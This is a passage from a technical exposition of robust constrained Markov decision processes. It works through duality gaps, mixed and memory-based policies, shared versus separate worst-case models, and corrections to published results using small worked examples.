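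Wang and colleagues showed this with a three-state example and a contamination set, under which the adversary can redirect a share $\delta$ of all transitions. In state 1 the agent chooses between action $a$, which gives no reward and leads to state 2, and action $b$, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to state 3. States 2 and 3 each give a reward of 1 and lead back to state 1. If the agent always chooses $a$, state 1 is the worst state because the next step gives no reward, so the adversary redirects the agent there. If the agent always chooses $b$, state 1 is the best state, so the adversary redirects the agent to state 2.

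Take $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.2$. The agent spends 58% of its discounted time in state 1 if it always chooses $a$ and 48% if it always chooses $b$. The average of these two occupancy measures has 53% in state 1, and only a policy that chooses $a$ on 55% of its visits there could produce it. But a policy that chooses $a$ more than half the time earns less than 1 per visit to state 1, so state 1 is again the worst state. The adversary redirects the agent there, and the policy spends 58% of its time in state 1 after all. (The occupancy measures printed in the paper leave out the redirected transitions. Putting them back changes the numbers but not the conclusion.)

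This rules out the standard proof, but it does not establish a duality gap. Duality depends on which combinations of reward and utility are possible, and those can form a convex set even if the occupancy measures do not. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives an example without model uncertainty. With deterministic policies, the set of occupancy measures is not convex, but the set of reachable values is, which is enough for a zero gap. The warehouse robot example showed that the gap can also be zero with model uncertainty. Wang and colleagues accordingly wrote only that strong duality "may not hold".

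The literature on robust MDPs also uses the term "strong duality" for a different result, which remains true. In an unconstrained robust MDP with a convex rectangular uncertainty set, it makes no difference whether the policy or the model comes first:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_0(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_\pi V_0(\pi,P).$$

Grand-Clément proves this with Sion's minimax theorem, which allows such a swap for functions that are concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's, over suitable sets. The return doesn't have this concave-convex shape, so he applies the theorem to a single step of the Bellman equation, with the values of the next states held fixed. The duality gap concerns the policy and the multipliers rather than the policy and the adversary, so this argument doesn't address it.

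Sion's theorem also gives a short proof of strong duality for CMDPs (Kitamura et al., 2024). The Lagrangian of a CMDP is the return of one combined reward, so it is linear in the occupancy measure, and the theorem allows us to swap the order of optimization over policies and multipliers. In an RCMDP, the objective and each constraint can have different worst-case models, so the Lagrangian cannot be written in terms of a single occupancy measure.

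### The two-state example with uncertainty

Now suppose the agent knows only that an attempted move succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The set is convex and sa-rectangular, since only one state-action pair is uncertain. Every successful move takes the agent out of the state that pays reward, so the worst model for the reward has $m=0.75$. The worst model for the utility has $m=0.25$. Hence

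$$\underline V_0(x)=\frac{2}{1+0.375x},\qquad \underline V_1(x)=\frac{0.25x}{1+0.125x}.$$

Neither worst model depends on the policy here, but the two models differ, and that difference alone is enough to create a duality gap.

Always staying has a worst-case reward of 2 and a worst-case utility of 0. Always moving has a worst-case reward of $16/11$, about 1.455, and a worst-case utility of $2/9$, about 0.222. The $x$ that gives a policy halfway between them depends on how much time the moving policy spends in $s_0$, which differs between the two worst-case models. In the reward's worst model, the moving policy spends 73% of its time there, so the halfway policy has $x=8/19$, about 0.42. In the utility's worst model, it spends 89% of its time there, so $x=8/17$, about 0.47. A stationary policy needs $x\le 8/19$ to reach the average of the two rewards and $x\ge 8/17$ to reach the average of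 the two utilities, so no stationary policy does both.

Set the threshold at the average utility, $1/9$. Slater's condition holds, because always moving exceeds the threshold by another $1/9$. Reward falls as $x$ rises, so the best feasible policy moves just often enough. The constraint $0.25x \ge \tfrac19(1+0.125x)$ gives $x\ge 8/17$, and the reward is

$$p^\star=\frac{2}{1+0.375\cdot 8/17}=\frac{17}{10}=1.7.$$

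For the dual, consider the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier:

$$L(x,\lambda)=\frac{2}{1+0.375x}+\lambda\left(\frac{0.25x}{1+0.125x}-\frac19\right).$$

Its derivative in $x$ is non-negative exactly when $(1+0.375x)/(1+0.125x)\ge\sqrt{3/\lambda}$. The left-hand side grows with $x$, so as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the Lagrangian can fall and then rise, but it can never rise and then fall. Its maximum is always at one of the ends. Always staying gives $2-\lambda/9$ and always moving gives $16/11+\lambda/9$. The larger of these is smallest where they are equal, at $\lambda=27/11$, so

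$$d^\star = 2-\frac{3}{11}=\frac{19}{11}\approx 1.727,\qquad d^\star-p^\star=\frac{19}{11}-\frac{17}{10}=\frac{3}{110}\approx 0.027.$$

| $x$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility | Lagrangian at $\lambda=27/11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.727 |
| 8/19 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.700 |
| 8/17 (best feasible) | 1.700 | 0.111 | 1.700 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.727 |

The gap is only 1.6% of the optimal reward, but the policies that attain the bound are much further from optimal. At the best multiplier, the Lagrangian has two maximisers: always staying, which collects no utility, and always moving, which is feasible but earns 14% less than the best feasible policy. No multiplier makes $x=8/17$ a maximiser. An algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian exactly and then adjusts the multiplier would switch between these two policies, because always staying violates the constraint and always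 moving leaves slack.

Choosing one of the two extremes by a coin toss at the start of each episode would give an average worst-case reward of $19/11$ and an average worst-case utility of $1/9$. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) uses mixed policies of this kind to restore strong duality.

### The curve of reward against utility

The gap is easier to see with $x$ eliminated. Write $u$ for a policy's utility. If $m$ is known, the reward is $2-u$, which is a straight line. In the worst case it is

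$$\underline V_0=\frac{2-u}{1+u}=\frac{3}{1+u}-1,\qquad 0\le u\le\tfrac29.$$

This curve is convex, so it sags below the straight line between its ends.

Each multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to a line of slope $-\lambda$, lowered until it touches the curve. The line's height at the threshold is the Lagrangian bound, and the dual problem minimizes this height over $\lambda$. If the curve is concave or straight, some line touches it at the threshold, and the bound is exact. If the curve sags, a line above it can touch it only at its ends. The line with the lowest height at $u=1/9$ passes through both ends. Its height there is $19/11$, while the curve's is 1.7, so the duality gap is about 0.027.

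The same calculation works for other parameters. Let $\kappa$ be the highest possible success probability divided by the lowest, which is 3 here. The general curve is

$$\underline V_0=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\kappa u}{1+(\kappa-1)(1-\gamma)u}.$$

It is straight if $\kappa=1$ and convex for every $\kappa>1$. So in this example, any uncertainty about the success probability creates a duality gap at every threshold strictly between zero and the highest worst-case utility. The values below show that the gap shrinks as the uncertainty decreases. The threshold in each row is half the highest worst-case utility.

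| Success probability | Discount factor | Best feasible reward | Dual bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.800 | 1.800 | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.780 | 1.784 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.700 | 1.727 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.620 | 1.678 | 0.058 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.9 | 7.672 | 7.985 | 0.313 |

The higher discount factor in the last row raises the gap from 1.6% to 4.1% of the best feasible reward. These figures cover one small family of problems and do not bound the gap in others.

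### An error in the published numbers

Ma and colleagues' construction proves their theorem that some RCMDP has a nonzero duality gap, but their numerical illustration does not. In the illustration, they use the same discount factor and range of probabilities but a threshold of 1, and report a gap of $21/22$. No policy can meet that threshold, because the highest worst-case utility is $2/9$. Their formula for the optimal policy gives $x=8$, which is not a probability. The derivation requires the threshold to be below $1/(1-\gamma)=2$, the total utility if every step yielded 1, but omits the requirement that $x\le 1$.

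The gap of $21/22$ comes from putting the infeasible threshold of 1 into both value formulas. The primal formula gives 0.5 and the dual formula gives $-5/11$. Ma and colleagues define the gap as the primal value minus the dual value, which makes it positive, but by weak duality the primal value cannot exceed the dual value. The dual formula is also invalid for thresholds above $2/9$, where even a policy that always moves misses the threshold and raising the multiplier lowers the bound without limit. Both values are therefore minus infinity at a threshold of 1.

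The latest version, from September 2025, still has the threshold of 1 and the figure of $21/22$. Both formulas are correct for thresholds between 0 and $2/9$, and at $1/9$ they give the values 1.7 and $19/11$ worked out above. The gap, defined as dual minus primal, is then $3/110$, and the theorem still holds.

### What the gap does not rule out

Ganguly and colleagues write that primal-dual methods are "not applicable" to RCMDPs because strong duality fails, but the example supports only a weaker claim. When there is a duality gap, the best Lagrangian bound is above the optimal value, so a method cannot prove that a policy is optimal by matching that bound. A method that returns an exact maximiser of the Lagrangian also fails in the example, because neither maximiser is the optimal policy. However, the gap does not imply that every algorithm with multipliers must fail. Ma and colleagues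 make the same point in their introduction, although they take the gap as a reason to develop RRPO, an algorithm without multipliers.

The two-state problem is easy to solve directly. Utility rises with $x$ and reward falls, so a search for the smallest feasible $x$ finds $8/17$. A modified Lagrangian, which subtracts a penalty of $3\,(u-\tfrac19)^2$ from the usual one, also works. Here $u$ is again the worst-case utility. The penalty offsets the curve's convexity, making the modified Lagrangian concave in $u$. With a multiplier of 2.43, its maximum is exactly 1.7, at $x=8/17$, so the modified dual problem has no gap.

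With the multiplier at 2.43, the original Lagrangian also has zero slope in $x$ at $x=8/17$, but this point is a minimum in $x$. Ordinary gradient steps, which move $x$ uphill while adjusting the multiplier, drift away from it even if they start close by. Whether a method with multipliers finds the optimum therefore depends on its update rule as well as on the duality gap.

A duality gap does not make a problem computationally hard, as the search over $x$ shows. The NP-hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues rests on a separate argument. A problem with zero gap can also be hard, because solving the dual still requires maximising the Lagrangian over policies. Even a solved dual may not identify an optimal policy. If the success probability in the example is known, the best multiplier is 1, and at that multiplier the Lagrangian is the same for every $x$. The dual then gives the right value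 but does not determine how often to move.

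## Do stationary policies suffice, or do randomising and remembering help?

The best stationary policy in the two-state example tries to move with probability $8/17$ whenever it is in $s_0$, and earns 1.700. This excludes policies that draw a plan at random at the start and keep to it, and policies that use the history so far. Either kind can improve on stationary policies in an RCMDP, although neither does in a CMDP or in an unconstrained robust MDP with a convex rectangular uncertainty set.

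### Why the simpler problems need no memory

In a CMDP, every policy with memory shares its occupancy measure with some stationary policy, which can therefore replace it at no loss.

The argument for robust MDPs is different. For an sa-rectangular set, let $v^\star$ solve the robust Bellman equation with the best action in place of a given policy:

$$v^\star(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v^\star(s')\Big].$$

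The minimising distributions together form one model $P^\star$, and $v^\star$ is also the optimal value of the ordinary MDP with this model. No policy, even a history-dependent one, has a return above $v^\star$ under $P^\star$. A policy's robust value is at most its return under $P^\star$, so no robust value exceeds $v^\star$. The stationary policy that takes the maximising action in each state attains $v^\star$. For s-rectangular sets, a stationary policy is still optimal if the set is convex, but it may have to randomise within a state. Wang and colleagues study 36 pairings of decision-maker and adversary and show more generally that a stationary policy is optimal whenever the robust Bellman equation gives the optimal robust value.

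Stationary policies suffice when only the rewards are uncertain. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves this for robust MDPs with known transitions and a convex, compact set of reward functions, which need not be rectangular. It also proves that the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards can be swapped. When transitions are known, any policy with memory can be replaced by a stationary one with the same occupancy measure, which earns the same under every reward function in the set. This reasoning extends to constraints with uncertain utilities. Each robust value is then a minimum of linear functions of one occupancy measure, so it is concave, and strong duality holds under Slater's condition. In RCMDPs, the loss of strong duality and any need for memory therefore come from uncertain transitions.

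### Why neither argument carries over

The CMDP argument replaces a policy with a stationary one under a single model, and the replacement may be different under another model. In the two-state example, an attempted move succeeds with a probability $m$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and the utility threshold is $1/9$. An agent that knew $m$ could collect exactly $1/9$ of utility by trying to move with probability $2/(17m)$, which is 47% if $m=0.25$ but only 16% if $m=0.75$. A stationary policy has to use the same probability whatever $m$ is. That probability must be 47% to meet the threshold for every possible $m$, so the agent moves far too often if $m$ is high.

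The robust argument fails for another reason. It requires a single value to maximise in each state and a single model that is worst for that value. With a constraint, the best action depends on two values that have different worst models. Fixing one model still gives an upper bound on what any policy can earn, but the bound may not be attainable. In the example, reward and utility add up to 2 under every $m$, so a policy with a utility of at least $1/9$ earns at most $17/9$, about 1.889, however much memory or randomness it uses. The best stationary policy earns 0.189 less than this bound.

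### Drawing a policy at the start

A mixed policy picks one policy at random from a list at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. For example, it can flip a fair coin to choose between always staying and always moving. This mixed policy meets the threshold exactly and earns $19/11$, about 1.727, which is more than the best stationary policy earns and equal to the dual value $d^\star$.

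The match with the dual value follows from a general result. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Proposition 3.1) states that strong duality holds for mixed policies if Slater's condition does. Let a mixed policy choose $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, and define its robust value as the average of the separate robust values:

$$\underline V_k(\alpha)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\underline V_k(\pi_i),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,m.$$

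Tossing a fair coin to choose between any two mixed policies gives another mixed policy, whose reward and utilities are the averages of theirs. Stationary policies lose this averaging property under model uncertainty. Since mixed policies have it, the best reward is again a concave function of the threshold, and the rest of the CMDP proof holds unchanged.

Allowing mixing does not change the dual value $d^\star$. At a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian of a mixed policy is an average of the Lagrangians of the policies it draws from, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Mixing does raise the best feasible reward to $d^\star$, so the duality gap of the stationary problem is the extra reward, on average, from being allowed to draw among stationary policies. Choosing the weights is a linear program, and with $m$ constraints some optimal solution uses at most $m+1$ policies.

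The paper restricts its list to deterministic stationary policies. There are finitely many of these, so strong duality holds even without Slater's condition, as long as some mixture is feasible. (The printed Lagrangian subtracts the constraint's surplus when it should add it, but the proof is unaffected because both versions are linear in the weights.) A mixture of deterministic policies can still do worse than a single stationary policy that randomises at each step, depending on what the adversary knows.

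### Does the adversary see the draw?

The definition above gives each policy on the list its own worst model, as if the adversary moved after the draw. The alternative is an adversary who knows the probabilities but must choose a model before the draw:

$$\underline V_k^{\text{before}}(\alpha)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,V_k(\pi_i,P)\ \ \ge\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_k(\pi_i,P).$$

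The left-hand side is a minimum of linear functions of the weights, so it is concave rather than linear. Concavity is enough for the duality proof, because tossing a coin to choose between two mixed policies now gives a value at least as large as the average of their values. Strong duality therefore holds under both conventions.

The two can give very different numbers. Suppose an adversary can send the agent left or right with any probabilities. On the left, the agent chooses either two units of reward or two units of utility. On the right, it gets one unit of each.

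| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose reward on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Always choose utility on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin between these two at the start, adversary moves after the draw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same coin, adversary moves before the draw | 1 | 1 |
| Stationary policy that tosses a coin on arriving at the left | 1 | 1 |

An adversary who sees the coin sends the agent in whichever direction is worse for the agent, but one who doesn't see it gains nothing from choosing either direction. With a utility threshold of 1, a mixture of the two deterministic policies earns no reward if the adversary sees the coin before choosing, while the stationary policy in the last row earns a reward of 1. To guarantee doing at least as well as the best stationary policy against an adversary who sees the coin, the list must include policies that randomise within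 states.

If the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, such as how slippery a floor is, the adversary should move before the draw, because the floor cannot react to a coin toss. Letting the adversary move after the draw is pessimistic but safe, since a mixture that satisfies its constraints against that adversary also satisfies them against one that moves before the draw. It also makes computation easier, because some single policy always maximises the Lagrangian, whereas under the concave version, where the adversary moves first, the maximiser may have to be a mixture. The two conventions agree in the two-state example because always staying earns the same under every model, so the worst model for a mixture is the worst model for the other policy.

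### If the system must run one policy

Ma and colleagues object that mixed policies redefine the problem, because the classical CMDP asks for one policy that may randomise at every step. The objection matters more in practice when the system draws a policy less often. A delivery robot that draws a new policy every morning meets its threshold on average over many mornings, whereas a controller that engineers draw once and install permanently does not. If a hundred machines in the two-state example each draw a policy once by fair coin, the fleet meets the threshold on average, but about fifty machines will always stay, never collect any utility and so violate the threshold permanently.

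CMDP constraints are also averages, so a feasible stationary policy can still fall short in a particular run, but its expected utility at the start of every run meets the threshold. With a mixed policy, if the coin toss selects a policy that violates the constraint, the expected utility for that run is below the threshold from the start.

This difficulty doesn't arise in a CMDP, because some stationary policy has the same totals as the mixture. Under uncertainty, that policy may differ from model to model, as it does for the fair coin. Picking one policy from the list doesn't solve the problem either, since always staying is infeasible and always moving earns less than the best stationary policy. With a single constraint, at least one policy on the list must meet the threshold because the policies meet it on average, but with several constraints there may be no policy on the list that meets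 them all.

For a system that must run one stationary policy, the restored duality gives an upper bound on the reward without giving a policy that attains it. Any randomising may also be unwelcome in some settings. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where a random policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator and is hard to explain to practitioners. He adds that policies with memory can be hard to store and deploy, because in the worst case they need the whole history.

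### What memory adds

A little memory goes further than the coin toss. Suppose that, with probability $5/9$, the agent tries to move until it first reaches $s_1$ and stays in $s_0$ from then on. Otherwise it always stays. Let $u$ be the utility of the first plan. Each attempt either succeeds and pays one unit a step later, or fails and leaves the agent where it was, so

$$u=0.5\,\big[m+(1-m)\,u\big],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u=\frac{m}{1+m}.$$

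The worst case for utility is $m=0.25$, where $u=1/5$, and $5/9$ of that is exactly $1/9$. The worst case for reward is $m=0.75$, where $u=3/7$ and the reward is $2-\tfrac59\cdot\tfrac37=37/21$, about 1.762. These figures hold even if the adversary can change $m$ at every step, because the same extreme value is worst each time.

The policy does better because it stops trying to move once it has succeeded often enough. If moves succeed easily, it soon stops giving up reward, and if they rarely succeed, it keeps trying. In effect, it adapts to $m$ without being given its value. The last column of the table shows this as the discounted share of decisions in $s_0$ that are attempts to move. That share is 47% in every row under $m=0.25$, because each policy only just meets the threshold there. The shares differ under $m=0.75$, where fewer attempts would be enough.

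| Policy | Worst-case reward | Attempts if $m=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best stationary policy | 1.700 | 47% |
| Fair coin at the start between the two extremes | 1.727 | 42% |
| Stop after the first visit to $s_1$ (with probability $5/9$) | 1.762 | 36% |
| Upper limit, as if $m$ were known | 1.889 | 16% |

The third policy is not optimal. If the first visit took three or more attempts, $m$ is probably low, and a second visit is worthwhile. Adding this second visit and lowering the initial probability to about 0.55 raises the worst-case reward to 1.764. The improvement is tiny, but it shows that the best policy can depend on details of the history that a simple stopping rule does not use.

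### Remembering the utility already earned

Memory can help even where there is no duality gap. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, give a three-step example. The agent first moves to one of two states with equal nominal probability. One state gives a unit of reward and the other a unit of utility. Both lead to a last state, where the agent chooses between a unit of reward and a unit of utility. The threshold is 1.

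An agent that remembers which state it came through can choose whatever it has not yet received. It then ends every run with one unit of each, and the adversary cannot change that by making one branch more likely. An agent without memory chooses utility in the last state with some fixed probability $q$. Suppose the adversary can move 0.1 of probability from either branch to the other and can change nothing else. The worst-case utility is $0.4+q$, so $q$ must be at least 0.6. The worst-case reward is $0.4+(1-q)$, which is then 0.8 instead of 1. (Ganguly and Ghosh put the loss at $\rho$ for a total variation set of radius $\rho$. Under their definition of the distance the adversary can move twice as much probability as they assume, and the loss is $2\rho$.)

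For memoryless policies in this example, the worst-case reward and utility always sum to 1.8. The curve of reward against utility is therefore a straight line, the duality gap is zero, and drawing $q$ at random at the start doesn't help. A zero gap therefore shows only that the Lagrangian bound is exact for the class of policies considered, and a larger class may still contain better ones. Ganguly and Ghosh conclude that earlier RCMDP algorithms are suboptimal because they search only among memoryless policies. However, those algorithms are designed to find the best memoryless policy, and their guarantees are relative to that policy.

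### A budget in the state

To avoid storing the whole history, Ganguly and Ghosh add one number to the state, the utility still owed. In an episode of $H$ steps with utility $g_h$ at step $h$, the budget is

$$c_h=b-\sum_{h'<h}g_{h'}(s_{h'},a_{h'}).$$

The budget starts at the threshold $b$ and falls as the agent collects utility. A policy may now depend on the step, the state and the budget. In the three-step example, the budget is all the memory the agent needs, because its value in the last state is 0 after one branch and 1 after the other.

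Such policies do not always suffice under rectangular uncertainty, contrary to their Theorem 1. Suppose the two-state system runs for three steps without discounting, so that the agent has two chances to move and can reach $s_1$ at most once, and the threshold is $7/32$. One policy tries at the first step with probability one half and, if the agent is still in $s_0$ at the second step, repeats the first action. It meets the threshold exactly and has a worst-case reward of 2.53. At the second step the budget is the same whether the agent tried and failed or never tried, so a policy that depends only on the step, the state and the budget must treat both cases alike. The best policy of this kind tries with probability 0.46 each time and has a worst-case reward of 2.42.

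The proof replaces a policy by its action probabilities given the state and the budget, and wrongly treats these as independent of the model. For the policy that repeats its first action, the chance of a second attempt, given that the agent is still in $s_0$, is 43% if $m=0.25$ and 20% if $m=0.75$, so no single set of probabilities matches both. The same obstacle stops stationary policies from sufficing, and it remains when the policy can also depend on the budget. Remembering the budget is useful, but in general it can't replace remembering the history.

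### The RCVI algorithm and its sample bound

Ganguly and Ghosh use the budget in an algorithm called robust constrained value iteration (RCVI). It assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any step, state and action. RCVI draws $N$ samples for each combination, estimates the nominal model from them, and puts an uncertainty set of known radius around the estimate. It then works backwards from the last step. For each state and budget, it computes the worst-case reward and worst-case final surplus of every action. It then solves a small linear program for the action probabilities that maximise reward while keeping the expected surplus at or above zero, up to a tolerance. If no action allows that, it maximises reward alone.

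The paper states that about $|S||A|H^5/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep both the loss of reward and the constraint violation below $\epsilon$ with high probability. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. But the recursion requires that the agent can expect to earn the outstanding utility from every state it reaches, while the original constraint requires this only on average, from the start.

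An example with a known model shows the difference. The agent lands with equal probability in a rich branch, where it can take a reward of 10, or a poor branch, where it can take a reward of 1. In either branch it can forgo the reward for one unit of utility. The threshold is 0.5. The best policy takes the 10 and forgoes the 1, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 and an expected reward of 5. RCVI assigns a utility budget of 0.5 to both branches, so it forgoes the reward half the time in each. Its expected reward is $\tfrac12(5+0.5)=2.75$. More samples cannot close this gap, because the model is already exact, and a very small uncertainty set around it would barely change the figures. A correct recursion would have to divide the outstanding utility among the possible next states, requiring more of it where earning it gives up less reward.

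The bound on the violation fails as well. In a variant of the example, one branch offers no utility, the other still offers a choice between a unit of reward and a unit of utility, and the threshold is 0.4. Always choosing utility in the second branch gives an expected utility of 0.5, so Slater's condition holds. RCVI finds the first branch infeasible and maximises reward there. In the second, it collects only the 0.4 still required, so its expected utility is 0.2, half the threshold. RCVI meets an infeasible state half the time here, although Ganguly and Ghosh write that it does so with negligible probability.

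The bound does cover estimation error. For total variation sets, the error in one step's worst-case average is of order $H/\sqrt N$ and can build up over $H$ steps to $H^2/\sqrt N$. Keeping it below $\epsilon$ takes about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ samples for each of the $|S||A|H$ combinations of step, state and action, which gives the stated total. With that many samples, the estimated worst-case values of a policy fixed in advance are close to the true ones. The chi-squared bound has the same order in $H$ and $\epsilon$. The KL bound also has the squares of the radius and of the smallest positive nominal probability in its denominator, so rare events can make the required number of samples much larger.

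Near-optimality follows only for a stricter problem, in which, from every state it reaches, the agent must be able to expect the utility it still needs, and only if every reachable combination of state and budget allows this. Some owners may want this stricter requirement because it prevents good prospects in one situation from offsetting shortfalls in another. But it differs from the RCMDP's requirement and can reduce the reward by nearly half, as in the first test.

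How finely RCVI divides the budget affects its computing time but not the number of samples it needs. Each constraint needs its own budget, so the augmented state space grows exponentially with the number of constraints. In a six-state test problem about swimming against a current, RCVI converged in about 50 iterations, while two methods without a budget needed nearly 500 just to satisfy the constraint. All three ended with about the same reward in the main comparison, so the experiment provides evidence of RCVI's speed but little evidence about the value of memory.

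## Do the reward and the constraints face the same adversary?

An RCMDP takes the worst case separately for the reward and for each utility, so these worst cases may come from different models. A real system has only one set of dynamics at a time. Some formulations therefore evaluate the reward and the constraints under a single worst-case model, and others keep the worst case for the constraints but drop it for the reward. All these versions are called RCMDPs, but the set of safe policies can differ between them.

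### Which model judges what

Wang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Kitamura and colleagues (2024) use separate worst cases for the reward and the constraints. Mankowitz and colleagues do the same in their main objective. Their algorithm estimates the worst-case return and the worst-case constraint cost separately, and raises the multiplier when the estimated constraint cost exceeds its budget. Their constraint-only objective still uses the worst-case constraint cost but computes the return under one model, and another variant averages the return over several models.

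Russel and colleagues define the problem with separate worst cases, and Kitamura and colleagues list them among the users of that Lagrangian, but their algorithm uses one model for both the cost and the constraint. They argue that costs and constraint costs are "coupled together in reality" because the system follows a single trajectory. They therefore choose the model that is worst for either the cost or the constraint, depending on which matters more. The printed algorithm actually selects the model with the lowest cost, which is the best case; the sign probably comes from a version with rewards. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) makes this shortcut part of the definition of an RCMDP. The constraint has to hold under the model that is worst for the reward, or alternatively both are judged under the model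 that is worst for the constraint.

Nobody knows in advance which model will produce the single trajectory the system follows, and a constraint that holds under the worst model for the reward can fail under another. In the two-state example, the worst model for the reward, $m=0.75$, is the best one for the utility. Under that model, trying to move with probability $8/51$, about 16%, is enough to reach the threshold of $1/9$. If $m$ is 0.25 instead, the same policy yields a utility of only $1/26$, about a third of the threshold.

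| Version of the problem | Optimal share of attempts | Reward in the objective | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate worst cases | 47% | 1.700 | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| Constraint only, reward at $m=0.5$ | 47% | 1.789 | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| Both under the worst model for the reward | 16% | 1.889 | 1.889 | 0.038 |
| Both under the worst model for the utility | 47% | 1.889 | 1.700 | 0.111 |

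Three versions give the same policy here because the example has only one number to choose. In larger problems they can give different policies, although all three always have the same set of feasible policies.

Making only the constraint robust does not restore strong duality. With the reward evaluated at $m=0.5$ and the utility at $m=0.25$, the best feasible reward is $34/19$, about 1.789, while the Lagrangian bound is 1.800. The gap is smaller than when the reward and the utility are each evaluated at their own worst case, because the two models are closer together.

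### One adversary for the whole Lagrangian

Bossens objects that the shortcut protects either the reward or the constraint but not their combination, and proposes using the model that is worst for the Lagrangian. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the same idea with several constraints. They work with costs. In terms of utilities and thresholds, their robust Lagrangian is

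$$L^{\text{sh}}(\pi,\lambda)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big[V_0(\pi,P)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\big(V_i(\pi,P)-b_i\big)\Big].$$

The superscript stands for "shared", because one adversary chooses one model for all the terms. In the Lagrangian $L$ of the earlier sections, each term has a separate minimum.

Bossens and Nitanda state their objective with a single minimisation over the model and the multipliers, carried out after the policy is known:

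$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P,\ \lambda\ge0}\Big[V_0(\pi,P)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\big(V_i(\pi,P)-b_i\big)\Big].$$

In this form, sharing the adversary does not change the optimum, which is still $p^\star$ (1.700 in the two-state example). As in the original primal problem, the multipliers rule out every policy that misses a threshold under some model and are zero for all other policies, leaving only the worst-case reward to maximize.

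The difference appears when the multipliers come first, as they do in the dual problem and in algorithms that hold them fixed while updating the policy and the model. For fixed multipliers, the shared Lagrangian is the robust value of a single combined reward:

$$r_\lambda(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\big(r_i(s,a)-(1-\gamma)\,b_i\big).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads each threshold evenly over the discounted steps. Maximising the shared Lagrangian is then an ordinary robust MDP problem, which dynamic programming can solve through a Bellman equation if the uncertainty set is rectangular. No such equation exists with separate adversaries. Treating the Lagrangian as one cost also lets Bossens and Nitanda reuse results about robust MDPs.

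The resulting bound can be worse, though, and is never better. Combining the rewards overestimates the Lagrangian unless one model is worst for every term, so $L^{\text{sh}}(\pi,\lambda)\ge L(\pi,\lambda)$ for every policy and all multipliers. Maximising over policies and then minimising over multipliers preserves the order:

$$d^{\text{sh}}=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L^{\text{sh}}(\pi,\lambda)\ \ge\ d^\star\ \ge\ p^\star.$$

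In the two-state example, reward and utility add up to 2 under every model. Substituting $V_1=2-V_0$ gives

$$L^{\text{sh}}(x,\lambda)=\min_{m}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,V_0(x,m)+\tfrac{17}{9}\lambda\Big].$$

If $\lambda<1$, the adversary picks $m=0.75$ to lower the reward. The best reply is to always stay, which gives $2-\lambda/9$. If $\lambda>1$, the adversary picks $m=0.25$ to lower the utility. The best reply is then to always move, which gives $16/9+\lambda/9$.

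| Multiplier | Bound, separate adversaries | Bound, shared adversary | Best policies against the shared adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.944 | 1.944 | always stay |
| 1 | 1.889 | 1.889 | every policy |
| 2 | 1.778 | 2.000 | always move |
| 27/11 | 1.727 | 2.051 | always move |

The lowest shared bound is $17/9$, about 1.889, at a multiplier of 1. It exceeds the optimum by 0.189, about seven times the gap with separate adversaries. At that multiplier the first term vanishes, so the shared Lagrangian equals $17/9$ for every policy under every model. Always staying therefore scores as well as the optimal policy even though it collects no utility, so a learner can't use this Lagrangian to choose between them.

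### What the shared bound measures

The same $17/9$ came up earlier as the most that an agent could earn if it knew $m$. The two numbers agree for a general reason. For fixed multipliers the shared problem is an unconstrained robust MDP, so with a convex rectangular set the policy and the model can swap places. Strong duality for an ordinary CMDP then gives

$$d^{\text{sh}}=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \max_\pi\Big[V_0(\pi,P)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\big(V_i(\pi,P)-b_i\big)\Big]=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ p^\star(P),$$

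where $p^\star(P)$ is the best feasible reward if the model is known to be $P$. The shared dual therefore describes an agent that learns the model before it chooses a policy. Its gap measures what it costs the agent to choose one stationary policy without knowing the model.

The looser bound holds for every policy, including those with memory, because no policy can beat the best one for a known model. The bound of 1.727 covers only stationary policies and mixtures of them. The policy that stops after its first visit to $s_1$ guarantees 1.762, which exceeds that bound.

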